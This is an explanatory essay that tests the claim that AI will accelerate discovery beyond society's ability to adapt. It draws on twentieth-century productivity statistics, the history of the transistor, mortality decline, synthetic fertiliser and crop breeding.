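# AI-driven discovery and society's ability to adapt: the evidence from twentieth-century applied science and from AI up to 2026

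## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Many people think material progress was faster in the twentieth century than in any earlier period, and they credit much of it to applied science. Some researchers now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up discovery again, perhaps many times over. Together, these claims raise the worry that new findings and technologies will arrive faster than laws, regulators, professions and ordinary habits can adjust.

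That worry contains two questions. The first is whether applied science moved faster in the twentieth century than before, and how well societies kept up. Relevant evidence includes statistics on output, health and patents, and the dates when laws and working practices changed. The second is whether AI will multiply the pace and, if so, whether institutions will fall behind. Because this is a forecast, the evidence consists of early results, economic models and comparisons with the past.

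MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. In a newsletter version, Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, asks readers to imagine all the progress they would expect by 2125 at roughly the last century's rate, then to imagine it happening within ten years. The forecast therefore depends on how fast technology progressed over the last century. If that progress was slower or patchier than people suppose, a tenfold acceleration would amount to less than they expect.

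### The argument in four premises

The case for worry runs as follows:

1. Twentieth-century applied science advanced at an unprecedented speed.
2. AI can multiply the pace of discovery.
3. Faster discovery becomes faster change in the world.
4. Institutions do not speed up to match.

Therefore discovery outruns adaptation.

The conclusion does not strictly depend on the claim about the twentieth century. Someone could think the nineteenth century changed just as quickly and still fear what AI will do. The claim can even weaken the conclusion, since a society that came through an unprecedented century in tolerable shape has some reason to expect it can manage another. How fast society changed is also a separate question from what caused the change. In *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945), Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, pointed out that in 1939 millions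 of Americans worked in industries that had not existed at the end of the First World War, including radio, air conditioning and plastics. Yet he named science as only one of three main causes of the country's gains since 1900, along with free enterprise under democracy and natural wealth.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, and in January 2026 he extended this prospect to science and the economy generally, according to Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?* In Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming*, the economics writer Noah Smith gives a simple reason to expect such rapid progress. If an AI agent can work as a researcher, the supply of researchers depends on chips and data centres and no longer on the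 number of talented people. Smith concedes that it is far too early to tell how much AI will raise the growth of total factor productivity, the usual proxy for technical progress.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as discovery. A breakthrough is a result that opens a new line of use or research rather than improving an existing one. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Maxwell replaced a patchwork of separate laws with four equations, which also implied waves that no one had yet detected and that later became the basis of radio. A system that only predicted the known measurements, even perfectly, would not have led anyone to those waves. AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, reports that scientists published about 500 times as many papers a year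 in 2015 as in 1900, while progress held steady or slowed by the measures Narayanan and Kapoor accept. More output from AI could widen this gap between publication and progress. So evidence that AI produces many results is weaker than evidence that its results change what people can do next.

Even if AI does produce those discoveries, they may not change the world. Techno-Science gives the example of an AI system that proposes hundreds of promising materials for energy storage. Engineers must still find out whether each one is stable, how it behaves in a battery, what it costs and whether a factory can make enough of it. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* adds that findings could accumulate unused because no laboratory, clinic or regulator can interpret them. The conclusion would still partly hold, because people would go without benefits that were within reach, even though change would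 not overwhelm them.

The premise about institutions requires only that they speed up less than technology does, which is a version of what legal scholars call the pacing problem. A regulator that needs ten years to settle the rules for a new class of product can keep up if one such class appears each decade. If classes appeared ten times as often, a regulator that doubled its speed but handled them one at a time would settle the rules for only two of the ten that appeared each decade. The main question is whether real institutions work one at a time or can hire people, work in parallel and use AI themselves.

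### Applied science and its disputed boundary

Applied science here means research aimed at a practical use, together with the engineering that turns findings into working products and methods. The definition includes engineering because of a long dispute over where technology comes from.

Bush's report is the usual starting point. He described basic research as work done without thought of practical ends, which yields general knowledge of nature and its laws. Applied research then supplies complete answers to particular practical problems. He therefore called basic research "scientific capital", the fund from which applications draw, and "the pacemaker of technological progress". He allowed that in the nineteenth century Yankee mechanical ingenuity could advance the technical arts by building on European discoveries, but he thought this was no longer possible. Bush also wanted public funds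 for basic research. American industry and government spent six times as much on research as universities and research institutes did in 1930 and nearly ten times as much in 1940, and almost all of their spending went to applied work.

Later readers turned this into the "linear model", in which basic science leads through applied science and development to new technology. The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, thought they had partly misread Bush. In his reading, Bush distinguished basic research by its search for more general laws and did not mean the phrase about practical ends as a definition, but people took it as one and inferred a radical split between basic and applied research. Roger Pielke Jr., in the University of Colorado's *The Origins of "Basic Research"*, traced the term "basic research" to American agriculture around 1920, where it meant roughly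 what people now call applied research.

Historians of technology criticized the conveyor-belt model more directly. Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian, held that technology is its own body of knowledge, made up of techniques and designs that work even when nobody can say exactly why. Engerman and Wright, in *Science, Technology, and Productivity*, quote his remark that humanity would have died out long ago if it had used only technologies it understood scientifically. Klein (2015), in *More on the Linear Model of Science and Technology*, cites Joel Mokyr's summary of Rosenberg's further point that technology gives science its instruments and much of its agenda, and that engineers sometimes did what scientists had declared impossible. In a 1993 passage that appears in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2020), Rosenberg saw no reason to doubt that modern economies need science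 over the long run. But he complained that people overlook how often new technologies emerge without any recent scientific finding.

The two views are easier to reconcile when the periods they describe are taken into account. Engerman and Wright accept that practice historically came before theory, and add that technology became increasingly science-based during the twentieth century. American firms began to set up research laboratories around 1900, and by the 1930s corporations were receiving more patents than individuals. Yet before the Second World War, the United States had higher productivity than the countries whose scientists were winning the Nobel Prizes. Engerman and Wright infer that a country did not need high scientific standing to grow. This is in tension with Bush's warning that a nation dependent on others for basic science would be slow in its industrial progress, although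 his warning was about the future rather than the period they describe.

Bud (2024), in *Applied Science*, traces the term through two centuries of British debate. According to a review of the book, *The rise and fall of applied science in Britain* (Lucier, 2025), the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge introduced the term in 1817 for knowledge that rests on empirical facts, in contrast to pure sciences such as logic, mathematics and theology. By 1880 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley wished nobody had invented it, since he recognised only one science and its applications. Around the First World War the term shifted from a kind of education to a kind of research. After 1945 British governments drew the opposite conclusion to Bush's and funded applied work, and from the 1960s politicians began to speak of "technology" and "innovation". By the 1990s references to applied science in Parliament had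 fallen by more than 85 per cent.

This disagreement affects the forecast. If Bush was right, new technology should follow with some regularity when AI multiplies basic findings. But if Rosenberg was right that much technology comes from making and using things, many more findings could leave large parts of it unaffected. AI can also assist engineers directly, which is one reason to include engineering in the definition.

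### From discovery to diffusion: the transistor

New knowledge comes to affect ordinary life in four stages. Discovery is learning a fact about nature. Invention is making a device or method that works. First use is putting the invention to a practical purpose outside the laboratory. Diffusion is its spread from first use to most of those who could use it. The transistor, the small semiconductor switch and amplifier that modern electronics depends on, went through all four stages at well-documented dates.

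On 23 February 1940, Russell Ohl, an electrochemist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was testing silicon as a detector for radar when the current through one slab jumped under bright light. According to the Computer History Museum's entry *1940*, Ohl and his colleague Jack Scaff found a seam, the p-n junction, between two regions of the slab with different impurities, one with slightly too many electrons and the other with slightly too few. Ohl had a practical aim but made a basic finding by accident, which doesn't quite fit either half of Bush's scheme.

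Invention took nearly eight more years, with a war in between. The physicist William Shockley conceived a semiconductor amplifier in April 1945, but it failed. John Bardeen suggested that electrons on the crystal's surface were blocking the electric field, and he and Walter Brattain began to study them. According to the museum's entry *1947*, on 16 December 1947 they placed two gold contacts close together on a piece of germanium and amplified a signal up to a hundredfold. Ohl's junction contributed to a different design, which Shockley conceived in 1948 and Bell Labs first built in 1951. The boundary between the stages is blurred here too, because the three men received the *Nobel Prize in Physics 1956* partly for "their discovery of the transistor effect", and Bardeen and Brattain patented the same feat as an invention.

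According to the Computer History Museum's *Amplifying History*, the first commercial product to contain a transistor was a Sonotone hearing aid that went on sale in December 1952, five years after the laboratory demonstration. Engineering problems caused most of the delay. Invention & Technology's *Sic Transit Transistor* reports that only about a fifth of the first transistors worked, and that some responded to a wave of the hand. Designers also had to rework their circuits, because transistors did the job of vacuum tubes differently. The American armed forces kept pressing for progress, and by 1953 they were paying for half of Bell's transistor research.

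Transistors spread at very different speeds in different markets. Hearing aids converted almost at once, and by 1954, 97 per cent used only transistors, according to the museum's entry *1952*. Computers took longer. Researchers in Manchester demonstrated a transistorised prototype in November 1953, but according to the museum's entry *1953*, it was 1960 before all new designs had dropped vacuum tubes. The transistor was still a minor product in 1955. Manufacturers had made fewer than four million in total, about as many as the vacuum tubes that American factories made every two working days. Semiconductor sales, which include diodes and rectifiers, grew from $15 million in 1954 to an estimated $195 million in 1958, according to Time's *Transistor Transition*.

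Twenty years passed between Ohl's slab and the all-transistor computer, and discovery and invention took about eight of them. If an AI had done both overnight, the other twelve years would have remained, minus any time it could have saved on the manufacturing problems, which were partly research problems themselves. One case cannot establish a general rule, but this one shows why the pace of discovery and the pace of change need separate evidence.

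### What would count as being outrun

Adaptation means the changes in law, institutions, professional practice and habits by which a society gains a technology's benefits and limits its harms. The most important adaptation to the transistor was in professional practice. Bell licensed the technology to other companies and ran seminars for outside engineers, and circuit designers learned a new way of working.

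Discovery outruns adaptation when people suffer avoidable harm, or lose a benefit they could have had, because the response came too late. It is not enough for a technology to arrive before a law that covers it. Sonotone, for example, sold its transistor hearing aid when no statute covered transistors, and it is hard to see whom such a statute would have helped. Adaptation lag is the time from a technology's wide use, or from credible evidence of its harm, to the rule or practice that deals with it. A long lag is a reason to look for damage, but it does not prove that any occurred.

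Harm from a delay is "avoidable" only if someone could have responded sooner. Users of the early transistor hearing aids recovered the extra cost within a year through savings on batteries, so an earlier product would have saved them money. But a manufacturer in 1949 could not have relied on a component that usually failed, so institutions were not to blame for the delay. Bush credited government coordination with taking penicillin from the early laboratory stage to large-scale production in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have needed. If officials had organised that work a few years later, wounded soldiers would have died without a drug that chemists already knew about, and discovery would clearly have outrun society's ability to adapt.

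Some harms are much harder to undo than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse are most concerned with hard-to-reverse decisions that come in quick succession, on matters such as new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy. A government that is a year late in controlling a new weapon may not get another chance. Other harms are more diffuse. Scientists writing in the Hindustan Times' *Dealing with the tsunami of AI and other new tech* object to the speed of change rather than to change itself, and observe that parents struggle to advise children on careers because growing up now takes longer than the expected interval between technological upheavals. A family that guesses wrong about a career can often recover, though with some loss.

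## The twentieth century measured by productivity

Economists estimate the speed of applied science indirectly, from how much more people produce with the same amount of work and equipment. By this measure, applied science advanced faster than ever before in some countries and decades of the twentieth century, but not in others.

### How growth accounting works

Output can rise because people work more hours, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because they get more out of the same hours and machines. Growth accounting separates these sources with one equation:

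growth of output = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of hours worked

The weight α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Using it this way assumes that businesses pay for labour and capital roughly what each adds to output. Labour costs take about two-thirds of income, so Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014), in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, set α at 0.3. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives a version for output per hour:

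growth of output per hour = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital per hour

Suppose output per hour grows by 2.5 per cent in a year while capital per hour grows by 3 per cent. The extra capital accounts for 0.9 percentage points (0.3 × 3), and the other 1.6 points are TFP growth. Statisticians infer TFP growth by measuring everything else and subtracting, which is why economists also call it the residual.

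In 1957 the economist Robert Solow applied this method to the United States for the years 1909 to 1949. He attributed seven-eighths of the growth in output per hour to the residual and one-eighth to additional capital.

Later economists attributed a smaller share of growth to the residual, mainly because Solow had treated every hour of work as equal. Better-educated workers usually produce more per hour, and the share of Americans aged 14 to 17 attending high school rose from 11 per cent in 1900 to 68 per cent in 1938. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, adjusted for the education, age and sex of workers in each industry. For 1899–1941 they attributed 60 per cent of the growth in output per hour to TFP, 26 per cent to a more capable workforce and 14 per cent to capital.

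Even after this correction, TFP reflects better management, data errors and changes in how fully firms use their equipment, as well as applied science. Measured TFP in American manufacturing fell between 1929 and 1933, for example, mostly because firms kept workers and machines that they were not fully using. Bakker and colleagues found that wholesale and retail trade, railways and farming contributed most to TFP growth in 1899–1941. That growth can include gains from larger shops as well as from laboratory products such as artificial fertiliser.

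### The American wave of 1920 to 1970

In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon divides American growth since 1890 into three periods. The table gives his growth rates for output per hour and the TFP growth rates that Bakker and colleagues report from his work. The last column is the difference between the two rates.

| Period | Output per hour (% a year) | TFP (% a year) | Capital and education (% a year) |
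|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82 | 1.89 | 0.93 |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

Capital and education together contributed about one percentage point a year in all three periods, so the mid-century acceleration came entirely from TFP. Gordon describes TFP growth in 1920–1970 as almost triple the rate of the other two periods. In the table, it is about three times the later rate and four times the earlier one.

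Small differences in annual growth rates become large over decades. At 1.9 per cent a year, TFP multiplies by about 2.6 over 50 years, so Americans in 1970 could produce more than two and a half times as much as Americans in 1920 with the same hours, schooling and equipment. At 0.6 per cent a year, TFP multiplies by only about 1.35 over the same length of time.

Gordon's explanation is that some inventions matter far more than others. The "Great Inventions" of the late nineteenth century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine, took decades to transform factories and homes. After 1970, he argues, progress narrowed to entertainment, communication and information processing, and slowed in food, clothing, housing, transport and health. Bakker and colleagues accept that the great inventions mattered but doubt that they dominated. They estimate that the sectors most closely tied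 to them produced about 38 per cent of TFP growth in 1899–1941. They attribute the rest to a wide range of industries in an economy where efficient firms could easily displace inefficient ones.

Growth in output per hour has slowed in two steps since 1970. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) reports that it fell to 1.75 per cent a year in 1970–2006 and then to 0.97 per cent in 2006–2016. The main interruption was from 1994 to 2004, when offices replaced paper and filing cabinets with networked computers and the rate rose to 2.26 per cent.

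### Were the 1930s the peak?

Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, argued that American technology advanced faster in 1929–1941 than in any comparable period, despite the Great Depression. He claimed that total factor productivity grew at its highest peacetime rate of the century in those years, and that engineers built up a stock of partly used techniques that fed the growth of the 1950s and 1960s.

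The first claim depends on which years are compared. When an economy recovers from a slump, output rises before firms hire many more people, so productivity seems to jump even without new inventions. Field therefore compared only years at the top of the business cycle. John Kendrick, who compiled the standard American productivity series, had measured the 1930s from 1929 to 1937 and found TFP growth of 1.6 per cent a year, slower than the 2 per cent of the 1920s. But unemployment was 3.2 per cent in 1929 and 14.3 per cent in 1937, so he was comparing a boom with an incomplete recovery. Field ended the period in 1941, when unemployment had fallen to 9.9 per cent, or about 6 per cent if people on government relief work count as employed.

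He then compared several economists' estimates, including one by Moses Abramovitz and Paul David. The table arranges them around the 1930s. The rates show annual TFP growth in the American private economy, excluding farming in all but the last row.

| Estimate | Period before (% a year) | Period including the 1930s (% a year) | Period after (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitz and David | 1.38 (1905–27) | 1.54 (1929–48) | 1.31 (1948–66) |
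| Gordon, in 2000 | 1.42 (1913–28) | 1.90 (1928–50) | 1.47 (1950–64) |
| Solow | 0.78 (1919–29) | 2.36 (1929–41) | 0.89 (1941–48) |
| Kendrick | 2.02 (1919–29) | 2.31 (1929–41) | 1.29 (1941–48) |
| Kendrick, with farming | 1.97 (1919–29) | 2.27 (1929–41) | 1.51 (1941–48) |

In every row, the highest rate is in the column that includes the 1930s. But Gordon later adjusted his capital figures, assuming that businesses had kept old equipment running longer during the Depression and the war. That put 1950–1964 slightly ahead, at 1.13 per cent against 1.05 per cent. Field thought the adjustment arbitrary, since worn-out machines also produce less.

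One objection is that war production explains the gains. American managers and workers learned as they built ships and aircraft in enormous numbers. The hours needed to build a Victory cargo ship fell by half in one ten-month period, and output per worker in airframe production rose by 160 per cent between early 1942 and late 1944. If those lessons carried over to civilian industry, the war could account for the high productivity of 1948.

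Field's answer rested mainly on timing. By the end of 1941 the government had spent only 2.5 per cent of its military outlay for 1941–1945. Rearmament had by then helped bring the economy closer to full employment, but factories had had little time to learn much from it. TFP growth slowed during and just after the war. The munitions industries as a whole raised output per hour by only about 25 per cent between 1939 and 1944. Output per hour in other industries fell in 1942 and 1943, as the war drew away skilled workers and investment.

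Field also looked for signs of new technology within particular industries. The strongest link between the 1930s figures and applied science is in manufacturing, where research staff rose from 10,918 in 1933 to 27,777 in 1940 and chemical companies brought out products such as nylon and Teflon. The link is weaker for railways, whose TFP grew by 2.91 per cent a year in 1929–1941, faster than in the 1920s, while their capital stock shrank. An analyst writing in 1940 attributed the growth to better organisation.

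Bakker and colleagues reject Field's ranking. Kendrick's series understated improvements in the workforce, so it overstated TFP growth before the war relative to later official figures, which adjust for those improvements. Making the same adjustment before and after the war, they estimate TFP growth at 1.86 per cent a year in 1929–1941, 1.98 per cent in 1948–1960 and 2.21 per cent in 1960–1973. Field later added a correction for the unemployment that remained in 1941, which would restore the 1930s to first place. Bakker and colleagues think this correction is unjustified because wages and prices were already rising quickly in 1941, a sign that the economy had little slack left.

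Their argument is more convincing because it compares like with like. But the rates for the three periods differ by only about a third of a percentage point, and all three are well above Gordon's figures for the years before 1920 and after 1970, so there was a wave whichever decade was its peak.

### Other countries and earlier centuries

Productivity in other rich countries did not follow the same course as in the United States. Bergeaud and colleagues calculated productivity for 13 rich countries from 1890 to 2012, using uniform assumptions, and smoothed the annual growth rates to show long swings. They found a large wave of growth that followed electricity, the internal combustion engine and modern chemistry, and a smaller, shorter one that followed computers. The large wave reached the United States between the world wars. Western Europe and Japan got its full benefit only after 1945,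 and Britain, the productivity leader in 1890, benefited little from it between the wars.

Before the First World War, TFP grew by about 1 per cent a year in the United States and in the countries that now form the core of the euro area, but by only 0.4 per cent in Britain. Bergeaud and colleagues' American figure is about twice Gordon's for 1890–1920, probably in large part because they count every hour of work alike and so include the effect of schooling in TFP. They warn that the older data are uncertain, although they trust the large differences between countries and periods.

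Europe's post-war boom came partly from catching up with the United States. In 1950, after a war that had wrecked much of their industry, Japan and every European country in the sample had productivity below 75 per cent of the American level. Their firms could copy American methods more cheaply than Americans had developed them. People also moved from farms into more productive jobs, which added about half a percentage point a year to French productivity growth between 1960 and 1979, against a tenth of a point in Britain and the United States. These decades are therefore better evidence of fast diffusion than of fast discovery. People still had to adapt to the changes, though, and faster than Americans had.

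The contrast with earlier centuries is much larger. Gordon writes that there was virtually no economic growth for millennia until 1770, and only slow growth in the following hundred years. The best-documented case is Britain, where the economic historian Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors estimated that income per person grew by 0.2 per cent a year between 1270 and 1700. At that rate income doubles in about 350 years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent. British income per person rose about 2.4-fold over the 430 years to 1700, while American output per hour rose fourfold in the 50 years after 1920.

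Growth during the Industrial Revolution was also slow by later standards. Bakker and colleagues note that British TFP growth never exceeded 0.8 per cent a year during or after it, compared with 1.3 per cent in the United States in 1899–1941. The economist Bradford DeLong concluded in *Cornucopia* that wealth and productive potential grew faster in the twentieth century than in any earlier era or economy. He added that even lower-middle-class households in relatively poor countries now have comforts that the powerful of past centuries would have envied.

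### A steady trend of 2 per cent

American income per person has grown at close to 2 per cent a year for 150 years, according to the growth economist Charles Jones, as reported on Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist (2026). Electric power, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived during that time, and apparently none of them changed the long-run rate. This steady growth seems hard to reconcile with any wave of productivity growth.

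Income per person depends on how much people work as well as on what they produce in an hour. By Gordon's figures, hours per person fell by 0.36 per cent a year in 1920–1970, which means Americans took some of their productivity gains as free time. From 1970 to 2006 hours per person did not fall, largely because more women took paid jobs. Between these two periods, growth in output per hour dropped by 1.07 percentage points, but growth in output per person dropped by only 0.71.

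Gordon puts growth in output per person at 2.46 per cent a year in 1920–1970, 1.75 per cent in 1970–2006 and 0.35 per cent in 2006–2016. An economy that started on a 2 per cent trend line in 1920 and grew at those rates would have been about 25 per cent above the line by 1970 and almost exactly back on it by 2016. Its average growth over the 96 years would be 1.97 per cent. The match looks slightly closer than it is because Gordon's later figures divide output by the number of people aged 16 and over, not the whole population. Still, a half-century of fast growth and a half-century of slow growth can easily average out to a steady line, especially on a chart that covers 150 years.

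Jones's observation weakens the premise in one way. His 2 per cent trend begins in 1870, so by income per person the twentieth century looks like a continuation of the late nineteenth, and the great break in the record came before 1900. Taylor adds that all the inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2 per cent. If so, a steady rate is not evidence that invention had little effect.

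### The figures up to 2026

American productivity growth has picked up since Gordon wrote. Official figures in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) show that output per hour in the business sector outside farming has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year in 2007–2019. The headline 3.6 per cent is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, and such rates are volatile. The previous quarter's rate was revised from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. Over the full year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose 2.1 per cent, as the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) confirms.

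Growth of 2.2 per cent a year over seven years is a recovery from the slump of the 2010s, but it is still well short of the 2.82 per cent that Americans sustained for half a century. The recent rate is also faster than Gordon's forecast of 1.20 per cent a year for 2015–2040. His forecast covers the whole economy and not just business, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. The recent figures measure output per hour, not TFP, so they do not separate the effect of new technology from that of heavier spending on equipment.

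### How far the first premise holds

Compared with the centuries before 1800, the premise holds for all 13 countries. Even in Britain before 1914, output per hour grew by only 0.7 per cent a year, but this was several times faster than income grew in the medieval and early modern periods. Compared with the late nineteenth century, the premise holds for the United States from about 1920 to 1970, and for Western Europe and Japan in the quarter-century after 1945, though part of their growth came from copying and the move off farms. It largely fails for the United States after 1970, when output per hour grew by 1.62 per cent a year, barely faster than the 1.50 per cent of 1890–1920.

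How much progress the forecast of "a century of progress in a decade" implies depends on the century chosen. A hundred years of total factor productivity (TFP) growth at 1.9 per cent multiplies productivity about 6.5 times, while a hundred years at 0.6 per cent less than doubles it. Over the last hundred years in the United States, growth was near the faster rate for about half the time and near the slower rate for the rest, so productivity rose roughly 3.5-fold. To fit that rise into ten years, TFP would have to grow by about 13 per cent a year, nearly seven times the rate of the best half-century on record.

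## What productivity figures leave out: health, food, weapons and inventions

Productivity statistics are based on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces, measured mostly at the prices buyers pay. When a child survives typhoid, that year's GDP includes the doctor's fee but not the value of the child's survival. Gordon argues that GDP greatly understates how much American life improved in the century after 1870, because it omits much of the value of running water, indoor bathrooms and lower infant mortality.

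Productivity figures also depend on the price indexes that statisticians use to remove inflation when comparing output in different years. If they overlook that this year's car is better than last year's, they record the improvement as a price rise. The American consumer price index did not cover cars until 1936. Gordon thinks these errors were larger before 1970 than after, so correcting them would raise the mid-century peak and make the later slowdown steeper. Death rates, harvests, bomb yields and patents offer a check that does not depend on prices.

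### Longer lives

By Gordon's figures, American life expectancy at birth rose from 45 years in 1870 to 72 in 1970, and infant mortality fell from 22 per cent in 1890 to under 1 per cent after 1950. The official infant mortality rate was still about 3 per cent in 1950 and fell below 1 per cent only in the late 1980s.

*The Determinants of Mortality* (Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, 2006) estimates that life expectancy in England, the first country to industrialise, was 37 years in 1700 and 41 in both 1820 and 1870. It rose by another 36 years over the next 135.

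Crafts (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, put a money value on the American improvement and added it to GDP. His method, which he took from the economist William Nordhaus, multiplies two numbers:

value of lower mortality per person = fall in the death rate × value of a death averted

Economists infer the value of a death averted from the extra pay that workers accept for riskier jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept $900 more a year for a job that kills one more of them annually, the implied value is $9 million. Crafts valued a death averted at 178.8 times GDP per person, which came to $9.2 million in 2012. A fall of one per thousand in the yearly death rate is therefore worth about 18 per cent of average income to each person (0.001 × 178.8). Crafts added this gain to income in the last year of each period and recalculated the growth rate. Over the 29 years from 1900 to 1929,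 a fall of one per thousand would add nearly 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

Gordon reports that this adjustment triples the growth of GDP per person in both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950. The exact multiple is unreliable because Crafts assumed that Americans in 1900 valued safety in the same proportion to their income as Americans do now. If poorer people give safety a lower priority, the gain is smaller. Cutler and colleagues call such valuations "admittedly heroic extrapolations". They also cite Nordhaus's estimate that longer lives were worth about as much over the century as all the growth in other goods and services, which implies that counting them would double growth. Murphy and Topel, in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, valued the gains since 1900 at more than $1.2 million for the representative American in 2000. All three estimates imply that GDP leaves out a large gain.

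### Who deserves the credit for lower mortality

Crafts's adjustment shows how much better off people were, but not how much of the improvement came from laboratories. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated that income growth alone accounted for only about 15 per cent of the rise in life expectancy across countries between the 1930s and the 1960s. China in 2000 had roughly the income of the United States in the 1880s, but the life expectancy of the United States in 1970.

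Medicines explain little of the early decline either. Cutler and colleagues put American life expectancy at 47 in 1900, and it had reached about 60 by the late 1930s, before doctors could cure most infections. The sulfa drugs of the 1930s were the first effective treatment for several of these infections. *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* credits them with cutting deaths in childbirth by 24 to 36 per cent and pneumonia deaths by 17 to 32 per cent between 1937 and 1943. Yet the drugs added only 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy. Vaccines against diseases other than tuberculosis account for about 3 per cent of the total fall in mortality, because those diseases killed relatively few people in rich countries by the time the vaccines arrived.

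Clean water was long the favourite explanation for the rest. An influential paper by Cutler and Grant Miller attributed about half of the American mortality decline in the first third of the century to water purification. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) disputed this in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, which compared 25 American cities that introduced different measures at different times between 1900 and 1940. Filtering the water cut infant mortality by 11 to 12 per cent, but treating sewage, setting standards for milk and adding chlorine had no detectable effect across the cities as a whole. They also reran Cutler and Miller's analysis and found transcription errors in the data, as they explain in *NBER's Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*. Correcting these reduced the estimated effect on infant deaths by two-thirds.

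Their results leave much of the early decline without an agreed cause. Better food is one possible cause. Tuberculosis deaths in Britain fell by 80 per cent before any effective treatment existed, and the physician Thomas McKeown inferred that well-fed people resisted the disease better. But he reached this conclusion mainly by ruling out other explanations, and between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries English aristocrats lived no longer than their worse-fed neighbours. Anderson and colleagues also note that their data begin in 1900, when the decline was already well under way, so they could not test the effect of nineteenth-century sewers and waterworks.

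The case for applied science is much stronger after 1960. Deaths from heart disease and stroke have halved since then, which accounts for 70 per cent of the seven years of life expectancy that Americans gained by 2000. Cutler attributes as much as two-thirds of that fall in deaths to medical advances and most of the rest to people smoking less. Cutler and colleagues tentatively conclude that applied science was the ultimate cause of better health in the earlier period too. Their argument for that period rests on the germ theory of disease, which doctors accepted in the 1880s and 1890s and which gave cities a reason to clean their water and parents a reason to boil milk. If they are right, early twentieth-century health gains came largely from putting a nineteenth-century discovery to use.

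Gains in life expectancy have since slowed. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) estimates how long people born in each year will live on average. Life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year from 1900 to 1938, but by only two and a half to three and a half months with each birth year from 1939 to 2000 (Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, 2025). More than half of the slowdown comes from death rates among children under five. Saving a baby adds about 70 years of life and saving a pensioner perhaps ten, so medical care for old people would have to improve much faster to keep up the earlier rate.

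### Food for six billion people

Crops need nitrogen but cannot use it directly from the air, so farmers relied on manure, clover and nitrate from Chilean mines. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, using high pressure and a catalyst. Carl Bosch's engineers at the chemical company BASF opened the first factory in 1913. World population grew from under 2 billion in 1900 to 6 billion in 2000. Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and technology, estimated in *Enriching the Earth* (2001) that about 40 per cent of the people alive at the end of the century depended on synthetic nitrogen for their food.

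With less nitrogen, farmers would have ploughed more land and people would have eaten less meat, so Smil's estimate does not mean that 2.4 billion people would never have lived without Haber. But it does show how heavily the food supply had come to depend on one industrial process.

Farmers also needed new crop varieties to make use of fertiliser, because heavily fertilised wheat grows tall and top-heavy and falls over. In Mexico the plant breeder Norman Borlaug developed short-stemmed varieties that stayed upright. After Indian farmers adopted them, India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. American corn yields stayed around 26 bushels an acre from the 1860s to the 1930s, then reached about 137 by 2000 as farmers took up hybrid seed, fertiliser and pesticides.

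*Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* (Pardey and Alston, 2024) found that American farms as a whole produced 4.6 times as much in 2007 as in 1910 with almost the same total quantity of land, labour, machinery and materials. Labour productivity rose 16.7-fold and land productivity 3.8-fold. Overall productivity, measured much like TFP, grew by 0.83 per cent a year in 1910–1950, 2.12 per cent in 1950–1990 and 1.16 per cent in 1990–2007.

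Economists at the US Department of Agriculture long maintained that farm productivity growth had not slowed. Pardey and Alston responded with a longer series, in which the rapid growth of the 1950s to 1980s looks exceptional and recent growth looks closer to normal. Part of that rapid growth could happen only once, because it came from a move to fewer, larger farms that was mostly complete by 1980. Nearly a third of Americans lived on farms in 1916, compared with 1.4 per cent in 2017.

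This achievement counts for less and less in national productivity growth, which is roughly an average of productivity growth in each industry, weighted by the industry's size. Farming's share of American GDP fell from 17.4 per cent in 1910 to 0.8 per cent in 2018, partly because food became much cheaper. Farm productivity growth of 2 per cent would have added about 0.35 percentage points to national growth in 1910, but less than 0.02 points in 2018.

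### Destructive power

GDP includes what governments spend on a bomb, but not what the bomb could destroy. The most powerful weapons of 1900 were torpedoes, naval mines and heavy shells, which held at most a few hundred kilograms of explosive. Britain's Grand Slam, the largest conventional bomb of the Second World War, held about four tonnes and was first dropped in March 1945. Four months later, American scientists tested a nuclear device in New Mexico that released the energy of more than 20,000 tonnes of TNT. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb equivalent to about 50 million tonnes, over 2,000 times as powerful as the New Mexico device.

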